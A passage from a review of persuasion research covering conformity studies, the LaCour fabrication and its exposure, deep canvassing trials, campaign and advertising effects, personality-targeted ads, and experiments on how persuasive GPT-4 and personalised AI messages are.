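 The cases may also be in the table for the wrong reason.

### Remembered because they worked

These three findings can't show what share of old research is sound, or that face-to-face effects generally replicate, because textbooks keep the classics that people can still reproduce, and a writer looking for durable effects will naturally pick those. If the German replication had failed, the door-in-the-face technique would be listed among the failures, and the remaining successes would still seem to have something in common.

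Selection also works in the opposite direction. Econlib argues that failed replications get more publicity than successful ones because debunking is more exciting than confirmation. Genschow and colleagues point out that most replication attempts have focused on findings published since the 1990s, so many older effects have had no modern test. A fairer comparison would draw older studies at random, record beforehand which ones involve live pressure and immediate behaviour, and repeat them all.

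### Saying it and believing it

None of the three main findings shows that people changed their minds. The Bern participants gave their political answers aloud, in front of five people who had all just agreed with one another. Each participant then filled in a personality questionnaire in a separate room. Franzen and Mader didn't repeat the five political questions there, so their study can't show how many participants meant what they had said.

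Older work suggests that conformity doesn't depend entirely on an audience. In 1955 Crutchfield had people answer anonymously, and 58% of those under group pressure agreed that a threatened society may suspend free speech, compared with 19% of those who answered alone. The groups had only 50 and 40 people, respectively, and even an anonymous answer doesn't show a lasting change in attitude when it is given moments after the pressure.

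Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, tested something closer to an ordinary political argument. After participants discussed a local issue face to face for 30 to 45 minutes, 38% changed their stated opinion, compared with 8% of a group that only read information against their view. The experiment had only 58 participants, and it can't separate persuasion from conformity because the discussion groups supplied arguments as well as pressure. Mallinson and Hatemi also cite work by Levitan and Verhulst, who found that political attitudes stayed changed after people met a group that unanimously opposed them, even without discussion. Group pressure can apparently produce lasting private change, but there is much less evidence for that than for people saying what the group says.

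## Campaign conversations and political advertisements

A canvasser at the door puts some of the same pressure on people as Asch's confederates did, since it is awkward to contradict a stranger face to face. But the canvasser soon leaves, and researchers can survey the voter weeks later without mentioning the visit. Canvassing studies are therefore a better test of lasting private change than the conformity experiments. The most famous canvassing study reported a large and lasting effect, but *Science* retracted it within six months of publication.

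### The LaCour study

LaCour and Green (2014) reported in *When contact changes minds* that one doorstep conversation could make voters more favourable to same-sex marriage. LaCour was a graduate student at UCLA, and Green was an established expert on field experiments. They described a study with 972 voters and 41 canvassers, of whom 22 were gay and 19 straight. Supposedly, both groups had large effects at first, but only the gay canvassers' effects lasted.

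LaCour posted data online for two studies with a total of 11,948 voters, who had supposedly rated gay men and lesbians several times on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). In the second study, a conversation with a gay canvasser raised ratings by 6.8 points, more than seven times the standard error. A reader checking for an inflated result would have found nothing suspicious, because the sample was large and the effect was well above the threshold for significance.

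David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found the problem because they admired the study and wanted to extend it. They and a colleague at Yale published a day-by-day account in *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015). Early in 2015, Broockman and Kalla noticed that voters' ratings were more stable than in any repeated survey they had seen. The response rates also surprised them, since over 12% of the people invited had supposedly joined and nearly 90% of those had answered again. They set their doubts aside and launched their own pilot on 6 May.

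Far fewer people responded to the pilot. Broockman and Kalla hoped to copy the original methods, so they called the survey firm they thought had done the work. The firm had never heard of the project or of the employee they asked for, and said it couldn't have done much of what the paper described.

They went back to the data that day, and within two days they and Aronow had found eight irregularities. The first set of ratings matched those in a 2012 national survey so closely that a standard test found no difference. There should have been one, because LaCour claimed to have recruited his voters in Los Angeles County, and even the national survey's Californian respondents gave a clearly different pattern of ratings.

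The later ratings looked like the first set with random noise added. People tend to pick the midpoint of such scales, and in the second study's control group, 231 of 1,203 people answered exactly 50 in the first survey, but only 34 of 1,039 did in the next. The correlations between surveys also fit this explanation. If two follow-up surveys are each the first survey plus separate noise, their correlation with each other should equal the product of their correlations with the first. Those correlations were 0.972 and 0.959, which multiply to 0.932, and the correlation between the follow-ups was 0.931. Real changes of mind usually carry over from one follow-up to the next, which would make the follow-ups correlate more strongly than that.

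Broockman and colleagues wrote that no single irregularity was conclusive, but they could closely reproduce one set of follow-up ratings by starting with the national survey data, adding noise with a standard deviation of 8.4, and cutting the results off at 0 and 100.

Green, who had suggested one of the checks himself, asked *Science* to retract the paper on 19 May, and the journal did so nine days later. The notice by its editor, *Editorial retraction* (McNutt, 2015), gave three reasons: LaCour had misrepresented the payments to participants, had made false statements about funding, and could not produce the original data. *The Unraveling of Michael LaCour* (Bartlett, 2015) reports that he admitted the $793,000 in grants he had claimed did not exist. LaCour did not agree to the retraction (Retraction Watch, *Science retracts troubled gay canvassing study against LaCour's objections*, 2015)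 and posted a rebuttal on 29 May. *The Problem With Michael LaCour's Rebuttal*, in Discover, explains why the rebuttal did not remove the suspicion that he had taken his first set of ratings from the national survey.

Broockman and Kalla caught the fabrication by trying to repeat the study. Correcting for publication bias would not have helped, just as it would not have helped with the apparently faked studies in the nudge meta-analysis.

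### A real trial in Miami

Broockman and Kalla then ran a real trial with the Los Angeles LGBT Center, the organisation whose canvassing LaCour had claimed to study. In December 2014, Miami-Dade County had banned discrimination against transgender people, and campaigners feared a backlash. The Center and a Florida group, SAVE, sent 56 canvassers to talk to voters. *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) reports the results.

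The conversations lasted about ten minutes and are an example of what campaigners call deep canvassing, which relies less on delivering arguments than ordinary canvassing does. Canvassers asked voters for their views and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. They then asked voters to describe a time when others had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to see a similarity between that experience and what transgender people go through.

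The researchers recruited 1,825 registered voters for what looked like an unrelated series of opinion surveys. They randomly assigned 913 to the conversation about transgender people and 912 to a placebo, a chat about recycling. Of these voters, 501 came to the door. The researchers invited only those people to the follow-up surveys, so they compared the two groups only among people who had answered the door.

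The placebo made the trial much cheaper. Without it, the researchers would have had to compare everyone they had assigned, and the 73% who never came to the door would have diluted the measured effect. They would have needed follow-up answers from about 6,600 people instead of 501 to get the same precision.

The design also reduces demand effects. The surveys had dozens of questions on other subjects, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had connected the surveys with the canvassers.

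Voters who had discussed transgender people rated them about ten points higher on the feeling thermometer. They remained more accepting in all four follow-up surveys, the last one three months later. LaCour and Green had claimed that only gay canvassers had lasting effects, but in Miami the effects lasted whether or not the canvasser was transgender.

The evidence on support for the law is weaker. The groups did not differ in the first two surveys. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many voters in the recycling group didn't know the word "transgender", so they added a definition from the third survey on, and registered this change before that survey. The canvassed group was then 0.36 points more supportive on a seven-point scale. The difference was 0.40 points after everyone watched an attack advertisement and 0.30 points at three months, but those two results are significant only on a one-tailed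 test.

### Three more trials, with smaller effects

Kalla and Broockman next ran three preregistered experiments with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters in seven places. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) compares them with the Miami trial, using an index of many questions averaged over all the follow-up surveys. The Miami effect on that index was d = 0.16. The figure most people remember from Miami, ten thermometer points, would be about d = 0.36 with the standard deviation of 28 used earlier, so it makes the effect look about twice as large.

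The first new experiment, on immigrants without legal status, took place in Tennessee and California before the 2018 midterm elections. Canvassers reached 2,374 people. The full conversation had an effect of d = 0.08. Support for policies such as legal status for people brought to the country as children rose by d = 0.11 after a week and was still up by 0.08 three to six months later. The share of these policies that people strongly supported rose from 29% in the placebo group to 33%.

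The second experiment returned to attitudes towards transgender people, in Atlanta, Cleveland, Jacksonville and Scottsdale. Canvassers reached 1,858 people, and the effect was again 0.08. In the third, canvassers telephoned people in the same areas whom the door-to-door team had not reached. They spoke to 2,637 people, and the effect was 0.04. Both experiments measured effects for a month.

The effect halved between the Miami trial and the next doorstep trials, and halved again when the conversations took place by phone. These figures include people who answered the door and then refused to talk. Among those who began the conversation, the effects were larger (0.22 in Miami and between 0.08 and 0.12 in the later trials), but they fell in much the same way.

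Kalla and Broockman attribute the decline to experience. The organisation in the Miami trial had canvassed this way for years, whereas none of the seven later groups had. The researchers had predicted a less favourable setting when they registered the two experiments on transgender people, which makes this explanation more credible than one devised afterwards. But first-time canvassers were also effective in Miami, so if experience matters, it may be the organisation's experience in training canvassers and writing scripts.

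The winner's curse probably inflated the Miami result somewhat, which would also explain part of the decline, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. The trial's standard error was about 0.04, judging by its reported test statistic. If the true effect was 0.08, statistically significant results from trials of that size would average about 0.11, and only about one trial in forty would find an effect of 0.16 or more.

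Even so, the effect of deep canvassing has replicated better than most effects in this report. It appeared again in three new experiments, which covered two topics and used canvassers who were new to the method.

### What the conversation needs

The immigration experiment also tested whether exchanging personal stories made the conversation more effective. In the full conversation, voters and canvassers told each other about their experiences with immigrants, and voters described a time when someone had shown them compassion. The canvassers listened without criticising hostile remarks. Another group of voters had the same conversation, with the same arguments and corrections of common misconceptions, but without these stories. This shorter version had an effect of 0.02, which was not significant, but the difference between the two versions (0.06) was significant.

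The full conversation lasted 11 minutes on average and the short one 5, so people may have needed more time. Kalla and Broockman reply that length made no clear difference in their next experiment. In one condition, canvassers exchanged stories with voters and showed a video of a transgender woman describing how a restaurant manager had tried to make her use the men's toilet. In the other, they only showed and discussed the video. The first took 10.5 minutes and the second 7.7, and both had an effect of 0.08, but the experiment was too imprecise to rule out a meaningful difference.

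Kalla and Broockman attribute the effect to the "non-judgmental exchange of narratives". The video result suggests that voters don't need to tell a story of their own, since a stranger's story seems to have worked without one. It also suggests that they don't need to recall being judged themselves, although such recall had been the main explanation for the Miami result. Neither experiment varied how canvassers listened while keeping the stories the same, so we can't tell how much the listening adds.

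Later experiments tested different kinds of stories separately. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice*, found support for "perspective-getting", or hearing about the experiences of someone from the other group. But personal stories failed to persuade people in an earlier door-to-door experiment on abortion.

### Ordinary campaigning

Most campaigns try to win votes for a candidate, and they are much less successful. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones. The experiments covered mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertisements from real campaigns in the United States.

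In the existing experiments, campaign contact in the last two months before a general election had an average effect of 0.13 percentage points (95% confidence interval: −0.29 to 0.55). The researchers' best guess is that a campaign persuades about one in 800 of the people it contacts, and the most optimistic figure they think the evidence allows is one in 175.

That interval is narrower than you would expect from the number of experiments, because one large mail experiment from 2004 has about 70% of the weight. Without that experiment, the same calculation gives an average of about 0.4 points, with an interval from roughly −0.4 to 1.2. The average is still small, but the interval now includes an effect of one point.

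The new experiments add evidence on face-to-face contact, where earlier evidence was especially poor. They used the same placebo design as the Miami trial, with canvassers from Working America, a group linked to trade unions. In the experiments that measured support within two months of the 2016 election, the average effect was −0.005 standard deviations (standard error 0.020). The same organisation had shown that it could persuade voters, raising support for its candidate by about 11 points in a 2015 primary in Philadelphia.

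Kalla and Broockman found several exceptions:

- **Ballot measures and primaries.** The average effect was 3.2 points for ballot measures (interval 1.4 to 5.0) and 4.5 for primaries (−1.4 to 10.4). They describe both as clear effects, but the interval for primaries includes zero.
- **Early contact.** When campaigns contacted people more than two months before a general election and measured the effect at once, the average was 2.1 points (−0.2 to 4.5). It becomes clearly positive only without a 2017 study that found little effect from several kinds of advertising.
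- **Heavy targeting.** Campaigns sometimes persuaded people when the opposing candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign took great trouble to find voters who would care.

In two campaigns, early gains in support disappeared. In a field experiment with Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas, television advertisements raised his support by about 5 points, but the effect was gone within a week. In Ohio in August 2016, Working America's canvassers raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by 0.12 standard deviations, or about 6 points. By election day, the effect on those voters was gone, and canvassing them closer to the election didn't work either.

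Working America also used its early experiments to find voters who were easier to persuade, then concentrated on them. Kalla and Broockman (2017) report in *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* that this produced an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race in one state. But canvassers did not choose at random whom to visit in these final weeks, and the average effect across four contests in Ohio and North Carolina was under one point and not statistically significant. Kalla and Broockman warn that these successes may be flukes.

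A ten-minute conversation can change attitudes to immigrants for months but not a vote for a senator. Kalla and Broockman attribute the difference to party labels. In a general election, most voters can choose by party, and by the autumn they have heard both sides' arguments many times. A ballot measure or a primary gives them no party label to choose by. This explanation fits the averages above, but the two kinds of trial also differ in method, since deep canvassers told stories and Working America's canvassers mostly discussed issues and candidates' records. None of the three later deep-canvassing trials measured voting, so it is unclear how many votes the change in attitudes would produce.

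### Advertisements

Few of the 49 field experiments tested television or online advertising. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) provide much more evidence on the immediate effects of watching an advertisement. They tested 49 advertisements in 59 survey experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign.

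On average, an advertisement moved ratings of the candidate it was about by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found similarly small effects regardless of party, state, date, sponsor or tone, although people often assume that a small average hides large effects in some cases, such as among independents or in swing states.

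Hewitt and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, studied campaigns' own tests. The company Swayable gave them its complete archive from 2018 and 2020, with 146 experiments on 617 advertisements and over 500,000 respondents. Like the nudge units' records, the archive included the disappointing results. Some advertisements were more persuasive than others, but common theories about what makes an advertisement persuasive did not reliably predict which.

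A campaign can therefore gain by testing several advertisements and running the one that performs best. Suppose the advertisements' true effects average one point with a standard deviation of half a point, and each test has a standard error of one point. If the campaign tests five, the top performer will appear to move voters by about 2.3 points, but its true effect will be about 1.3. That is about a quarter better than the average advertisement, but a campaign that takes the test result at face value will overestimate the effect by about a point.

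Research on consumer advertising shows a similar gap between published results and a fuller set of results. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) estimated the effect of television advertising on sales for 288 brands, which they selected without regard to the results. They compared sales in neighbouring counties that belonged to different television markets and so received different amounts of advertising.

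They measure elasticity, the percentage change in sales for a 1% increase in advertising. The average was about 0.02, so 10% more advertising would raise sales by about 0.2%. For about two thirds of the brands, advertising had no statistically detectable effect. An earlier meta-analysis of published studies had found an average elasticity of 0.12 for short-term effects alone. Selective publication is an obvious explanation for the difference, but some earlier studies may also have credited advertising with sales that had another cause. If companies advertise ice cream more in summer, sales and advertising will rise together even if the advertisements do nothing.

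### The results on one scale

In an evenly split election, one percentage point of support equals 0.02 standard deviations. This conversion makes most of these results comparable, although a shift on an attitude index is not the same as a shift in votes.

| Attempt at persuasion | When measured | Effect (d) | Points in an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep canvassing, Miami | 3 days to 3 months | 0.16 | 8 |
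| Deep canvassing on immigration | 4 days to 6 months | 0.08 | 4 |
| Deep canvassing on transgender people, four cities | 1 week to 1 month | 0.08 | 4 |
| The same by phone | 1 week to 1 month | 0.04 | 2 |
| Ballot measure campaigns | Near the vote | 0.06 | 3.2 |
| Early contact, general elections | Soon after contact | 0.04 | 2.1 |
| Late contact, general elections | Near the vote | 0.003 | 0.1 |
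| Working America, 2016 | Near the vote | −0.005 | −0.3 |
| 2016 presidential advertisements | Straight after viewing | 0.014 | 0.7 |

The brand results don't fit on this scale, because they measure how sales respond to the amount of advertising rather than how a person responds to one message.

Every effect in the table is below 0.2, the conventional threshold for a small effect. The advertisements had an average effect of 0.7 points, even though people watched them in a survey and answered immediately afterwards, which should favour persuasion. The two television experiments near general elections in Kalla and Broockman's review found effects of −0.4 and 1.2 points, with intervals wide enough to include 0.7, so we can't tell from the field evidence whether ordinary viewing produces an effect that large.

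### Small effects in close elections

An effect small enough for psychologists to dismiss can still decide an election. In 2016, Donald Trump won Wisconsin by about 23,000 votes out of nearly three million. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so about 11,500 switches, or about one voter in 260, would have changed the result.

At Kalla and Broockman's most optimistic rate, one person won over in 175, late contact would have been enough if a campaign had reached every voter, but no campaign can do that. With 300,000 conversations, a campaign would have won over about 1,700 people at that rate, and fewer than 400 at the best guess of one in 800. Advertisements have a smaller effect than a good conversation but can reach far more people. If an advertisement moved votes by 0.7 points and the effect lasted until election day, showing it to two million people would switch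 14,000 votes. The Perry experiment suggests that only advertisements shown in the final days could do this.

Effects this small are also very hard to detect. Researchers would need about 80,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.7-point difference in a simple comparison of voting. Asking people beforehand how they intend to vote reduces that number considerably, but a single campaign experiment will usually still be too small. A campaign can therefore spend heavily on something without being able to tell whether it would win a very close race or have no effect.

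The experiments also measure the effect of one more message while everything else in the campaign stays the same. They can't show what would happen if a candidate stopped advertising while the other side continued, or how much a campaign gains by changing its candidate's positions or getting better news coverage.

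## Messages matched to personality

Advertisers who target their messages assume that different people respond to different advertisements, but Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found that advertisements had similarly small effects on all kinds of voters. Suppose one advertisement moves introverts by two points and extraverts not at all, and another does the reverse. If half the audience are introverts, showing everybody the same advertisement moves people by one point on average, while showing each group the one that works on them moves everybody by two. But if both advertisements move everybody by one point, matching gains nothing, however much the advertiser knows about each person.

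### Facebook Likes as a personality test

The best-known evidence for matching comes from *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), which describes three campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people, mostly on Facebook. The team reported that matched advertisements got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases.

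Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the team selected them by their Likes, the pages and topics that users say they enjoy. The team had a database of users who had shared their Likes and filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire. They used it to find the Likes whose fans scored highest or lowest on a trait. For example, fans of "Stargate" tended to be introverted, and fans of "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted.

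The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women. The team wrote some advertisements for extraverts and others for introverts, and showed both kinds to both audiences for a week. The second campaign did the same for a crossword app, with openness to experience (a preference for novelty over convention) in place of extraversion. The third advertised a puzzle game to one audience, whose Likes suggested introversion. The team compared the company's usual text ("Ready? FIRE!") with a calmer one that offered a puzzle to wind down with after a hard day.

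Because the third campaign had only one audience, it's hard to tell whether its text suited introverts in particular or was better for everyone. Matz and colleagues report a further analysis suggesting that general appeal doesn't fully explain the result.

### Five purchases in 100,000

The relative gains sound impressive, but hardly anyone who sees an online advertisement buys anything. These rates come from the study's own counts:

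| Campaign | Matched, per 100,000 people reached | Comparison, per 100,000 | Relative gain | Extra per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer, purchases | 15.1 | 9.8 (mismatched) | 54% | 5 |
| Crossword app, installs | 661 | 507 (mismatched) | 30% | 154 |
| Puzzle game, installs | 374 | 324 (usual text) | 15% | 50 |

The largest relative gain, 54%, is also the smallest in absolute terms. The retailer made one extra sale for about every 19,000 women who saw a matched advertisement instead of a mismatched one. The usual odds-ratio conversion puts the 54% gain at about d = 0.24, which looks larger than the effect of deep canvassing in Miami (0.16), even though almost all the women did the same thing either way.

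The difference would still matter to the retailer. Based on the study's costs, each purchase took about £8 of advertising with matched advertisements and nearly £13 with mismatched ones. An advertiser already planning to reach a million people gains from any improvement in a tiny response rate, but that doesn't mean the advertisement has much influence on any one of them.

The large audience also makes the evidence look more precise than it is. The beauty campaign reached 3.1 million people but produced only 390 purchases, 238 from matched advertisements and 152 from mismatched ones. Most of the gain came from introverts, who were nearly twice as likely to buy after a matched advertisement. Among extraverts the gain was about 26%, which is not statistically significant in a simple test. In the crossword campaign, people low in openness installed the app more than twice as often after a matched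 advertisement, while people high in openness installed it slightly less often.

The clicks in the beauty campaign are harder to explain, because matched and mismatched advertisements had the same click rate, 0.33%. The whole difference in purchases arose after the click. Of the people who clicked, 4.6% of the matched group bought something, compared with 3.0% of the mismatched group. Perhaps a well-matched advertisement attracts fewer idle clicks and more from women who mean to buy, or perhaps the two groups contained different women to begin with.

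### Who saw which advertisement

Eckles and colleagues raised that second possibility in a published reply. The researchers had not randomly assigned women to advertisements. Facebook's software selects the audience for each advertisement separately, favouring users it predicts will respond. The groups may therefore have differed before seeing the advertisements, and some people may have seen both versions.

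In *Reply to Eckles et al.*, Matz and colleagues agreed that the software could threaten field studies in general, but thought it unlikely to explain their pattern of results. They reasonably argued that if the software simply found keen shoppers for every advertisement, it would raise purchases in all the groups. To produce a false matching effect, it would have to find better customers for the introverted advertisement among introverts, and for the extraverted one among extraverts.

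That is plausible because the software's job is to learn which users respond to which advertisement. It would not have to do this very well, since the two groups' totals would have been equal if 43 of the 238 purchases in the matched group had fallen in the mismatched group instead. Delivery was also uneven in the crossword campaign, where the matched advertisement reached 18,210 people low in openness and the mismatched one reached 8,926. Spending was similarly uneven, and either the advertisers or the platform could have caused that.

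Matz and colleagues encouraged others to repeat the work with Facebook's newer tools for comparing advertisements. But Braun and Schwartz (2021), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, argue that these tools have the same flaw, because platforms still deliver each advertisement to a different mix of users. The campaigns are therefore suggestive evidence for matching. To find out whether the message itself made the difference, researchers have to control who sees it, and so far they have mostly gone back to survey experiments to do that.

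### Ratings of matched text

Writing a separate advertisement for every personality used to be expensive, but language models have made it cheap. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), by Matz and a partly different team, tested personalised text written by a language model. In one experiment, participants rated several AI-written advertisements for an iPhone. More extraverted participants gave higher ratings to the advertisement written for extraverts, and they said they would pay $33 more for each standard deviation increase in extraversion. The corresponding increase for openness was $19, which was not significant.

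These findings concern opinions about advertisements and a hypothetical price, so they can't confirm the purchase results from the 2017 campaigns. An extravert may feel that a lively phone advertisement suits her without wanting the phone any more than before.

Research on political advertisements has relied on the same kind of measure. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, 2,851 people across four British samples each rated ten advertisements for persuasiveness. The article justifies these ratings with the meta-analytic correlation of 0.41 from the opening section, but a correlation of that size makes them only weak evidence of attitudes. A 2025 follow-up, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that people still preferred advertisements matched to their openness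 after a warning. The preference therefore seems repeatable, but neither project shows how much the matched advertisements change people's political views.

### Targeting political messages

Political targeting became notorious after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data from 50 million voters during the 2016 presidential campaign. The firm's methods were never publicly tested, but two later survey experiments randomised who saw a targeted political message and measured attitudes.

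Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, matched messages to people using test data rather than a theory of which message suits which person. They first tested a set of policy advertisements, then used machine learning to predict which one would work best for each kind of viewer. With new participants, this approach beat their untargeted strategies by 70% or more on average when all the messages concerned the same policy. The advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies they studied. Like the gains on Facebook, the 70% is relative, so if an untargeted advertisement moves people by two points, targeting would add about 1.4.

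The targeting worked without much data. MIT Sloan reports that targeting on a combination of attributes, such as ideology, age and moral values, was no more effective than targeting on one. This is why Rand, one of the researchers, could say "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works" even though targeting on one attribute did work. Campaigns have long sent different advertisements to Democrats and Republicans, which requires no psychological profile.

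In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write the messages. Participants supplied personal details such as their age and politics. One group read messages of about 200 words, each on one of four issues, that GPT-4 had tailored to their real details, and a second group read messages tailored to false details. A third group read the message GPT-4 wrote when asked for the best argument for a general audience, and a fourth group served as the control.

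The general message raised support by 6.20 percentage points, the correctly targeted one by 4.83 and the wrongly targeted one by 3.12. The difference between the first two was not significant (p = 0.23). That p-value implies a confidence interval from about 3.6 points worse to 0.9 points better for targeting, so a large advantage from targeting is unlikely, at least for this model and these prompts. Each extra personal detail added 0.13 points on average, which was also not significant.

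On support for NATO, correct targeting beat false targeting by 4.7 points but did 2.8 points worse than the general message. A researcher who had compared only matched with mismatched messages would have reported a large benefit from matching, when the mismatched message had just been poor. Two of the three Facebook campaigns made that comparison, so even if Facebook had assigned people at random, the campaigns would not have shown that matching beats a good advertisement aimed at everyone.

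Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments on these issues may appeal to most people, or that GPT-4 may have only a crude idea of what, say, an older Democrat thinks. Better models could form a more accurate idea of what such groups think, but they would not change how widely the best arguments appeal.

### Debating GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) studied live debates rather than single messages in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They recruited 900 Americans online and assigned each a topic, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and a side to argue. Participants debated a person or GPT-4 in writing for about ten minutes. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before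 and after the debate.

Participants who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal data had 81.2% higher odds of ending closer to their opponent's side than participants who debated humans without that access (confidence interval 26% to 161%).

"81% higher odds" refers to the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If half of those who debated a human ended above some point on the agreement scale, their odds were 1 to 1. Raising those odds by 81% makes them 1.81 to 1, which means about 64% would end above that point. If only 10% had ended above it after debating a human, the same increase would bring the share to about 17%. The figure therefore does not mean that GPT-4 persuaded 81% of people, or 81% more people than humans did.

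The paper's other headline figure, 64.4%, is the same result expressed as a probability (1.812 divided by 2.812). If participants from the two groups are paired by similar starting views, and pairs who end up agreeing equally with their opponents are left out, the one who debated GPT-4 agrees more in 64.4% of pairs. A simpler analysis put the advantage at 0.36 points (0.12 to 0.60) on the 1-to-5 scale, or 9% of its range.

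That is an advantage over a human debater. On average, participants moved away from their opponent's view in every condition except personalised GPT-4. They had just spent ten minutes arguing for an assigned side, rather like the students who wrote essays for higher tuition fees, and may have partly persuaded themselves. GPT-4 had to overcome this, which makes its result more impressive in one way. But because participants moved away from the human debaters' views, their net movement towards GPT-4's side was probably smaller than 0.36.

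The two groups behind the 81% figure differed both in the opponent and in whether it had personal data, so the figure can't be credited to personalisation. The fair comparison is between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it. Salvi and colleagues first reported that difference as significant (p = 0.04), but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error, which raised the p-value to 0.07. The odds were an estimated 48.7% higher with the data, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6%. Salvi and colleagues now advise caution about attributing the advantage to personalisation rather than to GPT-4's general ability to persuade.

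With 150 debates in each of the two GPT-4 conditions, the estimated advantage from personal data had to be at least about 53% to reach statistical significance, and the experiment had 80% power only if the true advantage was at least about 84%. The experiment would usually have missed a modest benefit, and any significant estimate would have exaggerated it.

### Static text, live debate and personal data

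After the correction, the two GPT-4 experiments conflict much less than they appear to from their headline results. The upper end of Hackenburg and Margetts's interval, a gain of 0.9 points, would be roughly 6% higher odds if ratings have a standard deviation of 28. Both that value and no effect are well within the interval from Salvi and colleagues.

Other experiments give little sign that personal data is more useful in live debate, although a debater could use it to choose later arguments as well as the first. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), a model that used personal information in a debate was less persuasive than arguments people simply read. Only a version that combined personalisation with fabricated statistics was consistently more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) found attitude changes of 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but neither tailoring the message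 nor letting people talk with the AI clearly beat a single generic message. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) likewise found that personalisation contributed less to AI's persuasive power than training and prompting did.

These results don't refute the original claim about personality, because most of the experiments gave the model demographic and political details. Someone's age and party are weak evidence of whether they would enjoy a loud cosmetics advertisement. Taste may also matter more for buying cosmetics than for judging a policy such as sanctions on China, where a good argument probably persuades both introverts and extraverts.

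A direct test would randomly assign people to a personality-matched advertisement or to the best general one, and count their purchases. At the beauty retailer's purchase rates, the test would need about 700,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain as large as the one reported. If matching beat the general advertisement by only half as much, it would need about 2.5 million in each group.

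## Correcting false beliefs, from printed facts to AI dialogues

When a famous persuasion experiment fails to replicate, people usually turn out to be harder to influence than the original suggested. Factual corrections are an exception. A widely cited 2010 article reported that correcting a false belief could strengthen it, but in much larger experiments, corrections mostly moved people towards the facts.

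### The backfire effect

Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, asked students to read mock news articles about disputed political claims. They ran their first experiment in autumn 2005, when many Americans still believed that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 invasion. At a Catholic university in the Midwest, 130 students read about a speech in which President Bush warned that Saddam Hussein might have passed weapons to terrorists. For some students, the article also described the Duelfer Report, which had found no stockpiles and no active weapons programme. All the students then rated their agreement with the claim that Iraq had had the weapons but had hidden or destroyed them in time.

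Among the 97 students who were not conservative, 22% agreed after the plain article and 13% after the correction. Among the 33 conservatives, agreement rose from 32% to 64%. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect. They suggested that people silently argue against unwelcome information and may end up with more reasons for their original view than before.

With 33 people in two groups, a difference of 32 percentage points just misses significance in a simple comparison. The significant result came from a statistical model that used all 130 students and tested whether the correction worked differently on more conservative students. That result did not recur in spring 2006, when Nyhan and Reifler gave another 197 students a simpler article and question about Iraq. This time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe Iraq had the weapons. Nyhan and Reifler thought conservatives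 might have followed the Bush administration as it moved away from the weapons argument, or might have come to care less about the war. But Gelman and Carlin warned that small subgroups can produce significant estimates with the wrong sign, so conservatives' response to the correction may not have changed between the two studies.

Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for backfire on the polarised issues where it seemed most likely. They ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, and included the original article about Iraq. Participants read misleading statements by politicians, with or without a correction. None of the corrections backfired. According to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. Whether the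 politician shared the participant's ideology made only a small difference.

A separate team, Guess and Coppock (2018), found no backfire in three more survey experiments, one with a nationally representative sample (*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*).

Nyhan now agrees, and in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021) he calls these effects "extremely rare in practice" and points out that only two of the five original experiments showed one. He thinks false beliefs survive mainly because corrections either don't reach the right people or wear off. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of Americans who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans believed he was born in the United States, but by 2012 that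 share had fallen back to its earlier level.

### Dialogues with believers

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that corrections of conspiracy theories fail because they are too general. Two people may believe the same theory for different reasons, and a standard fact sheet may address neither person's reasons. A language model can respond to whatever reasons a person gives.

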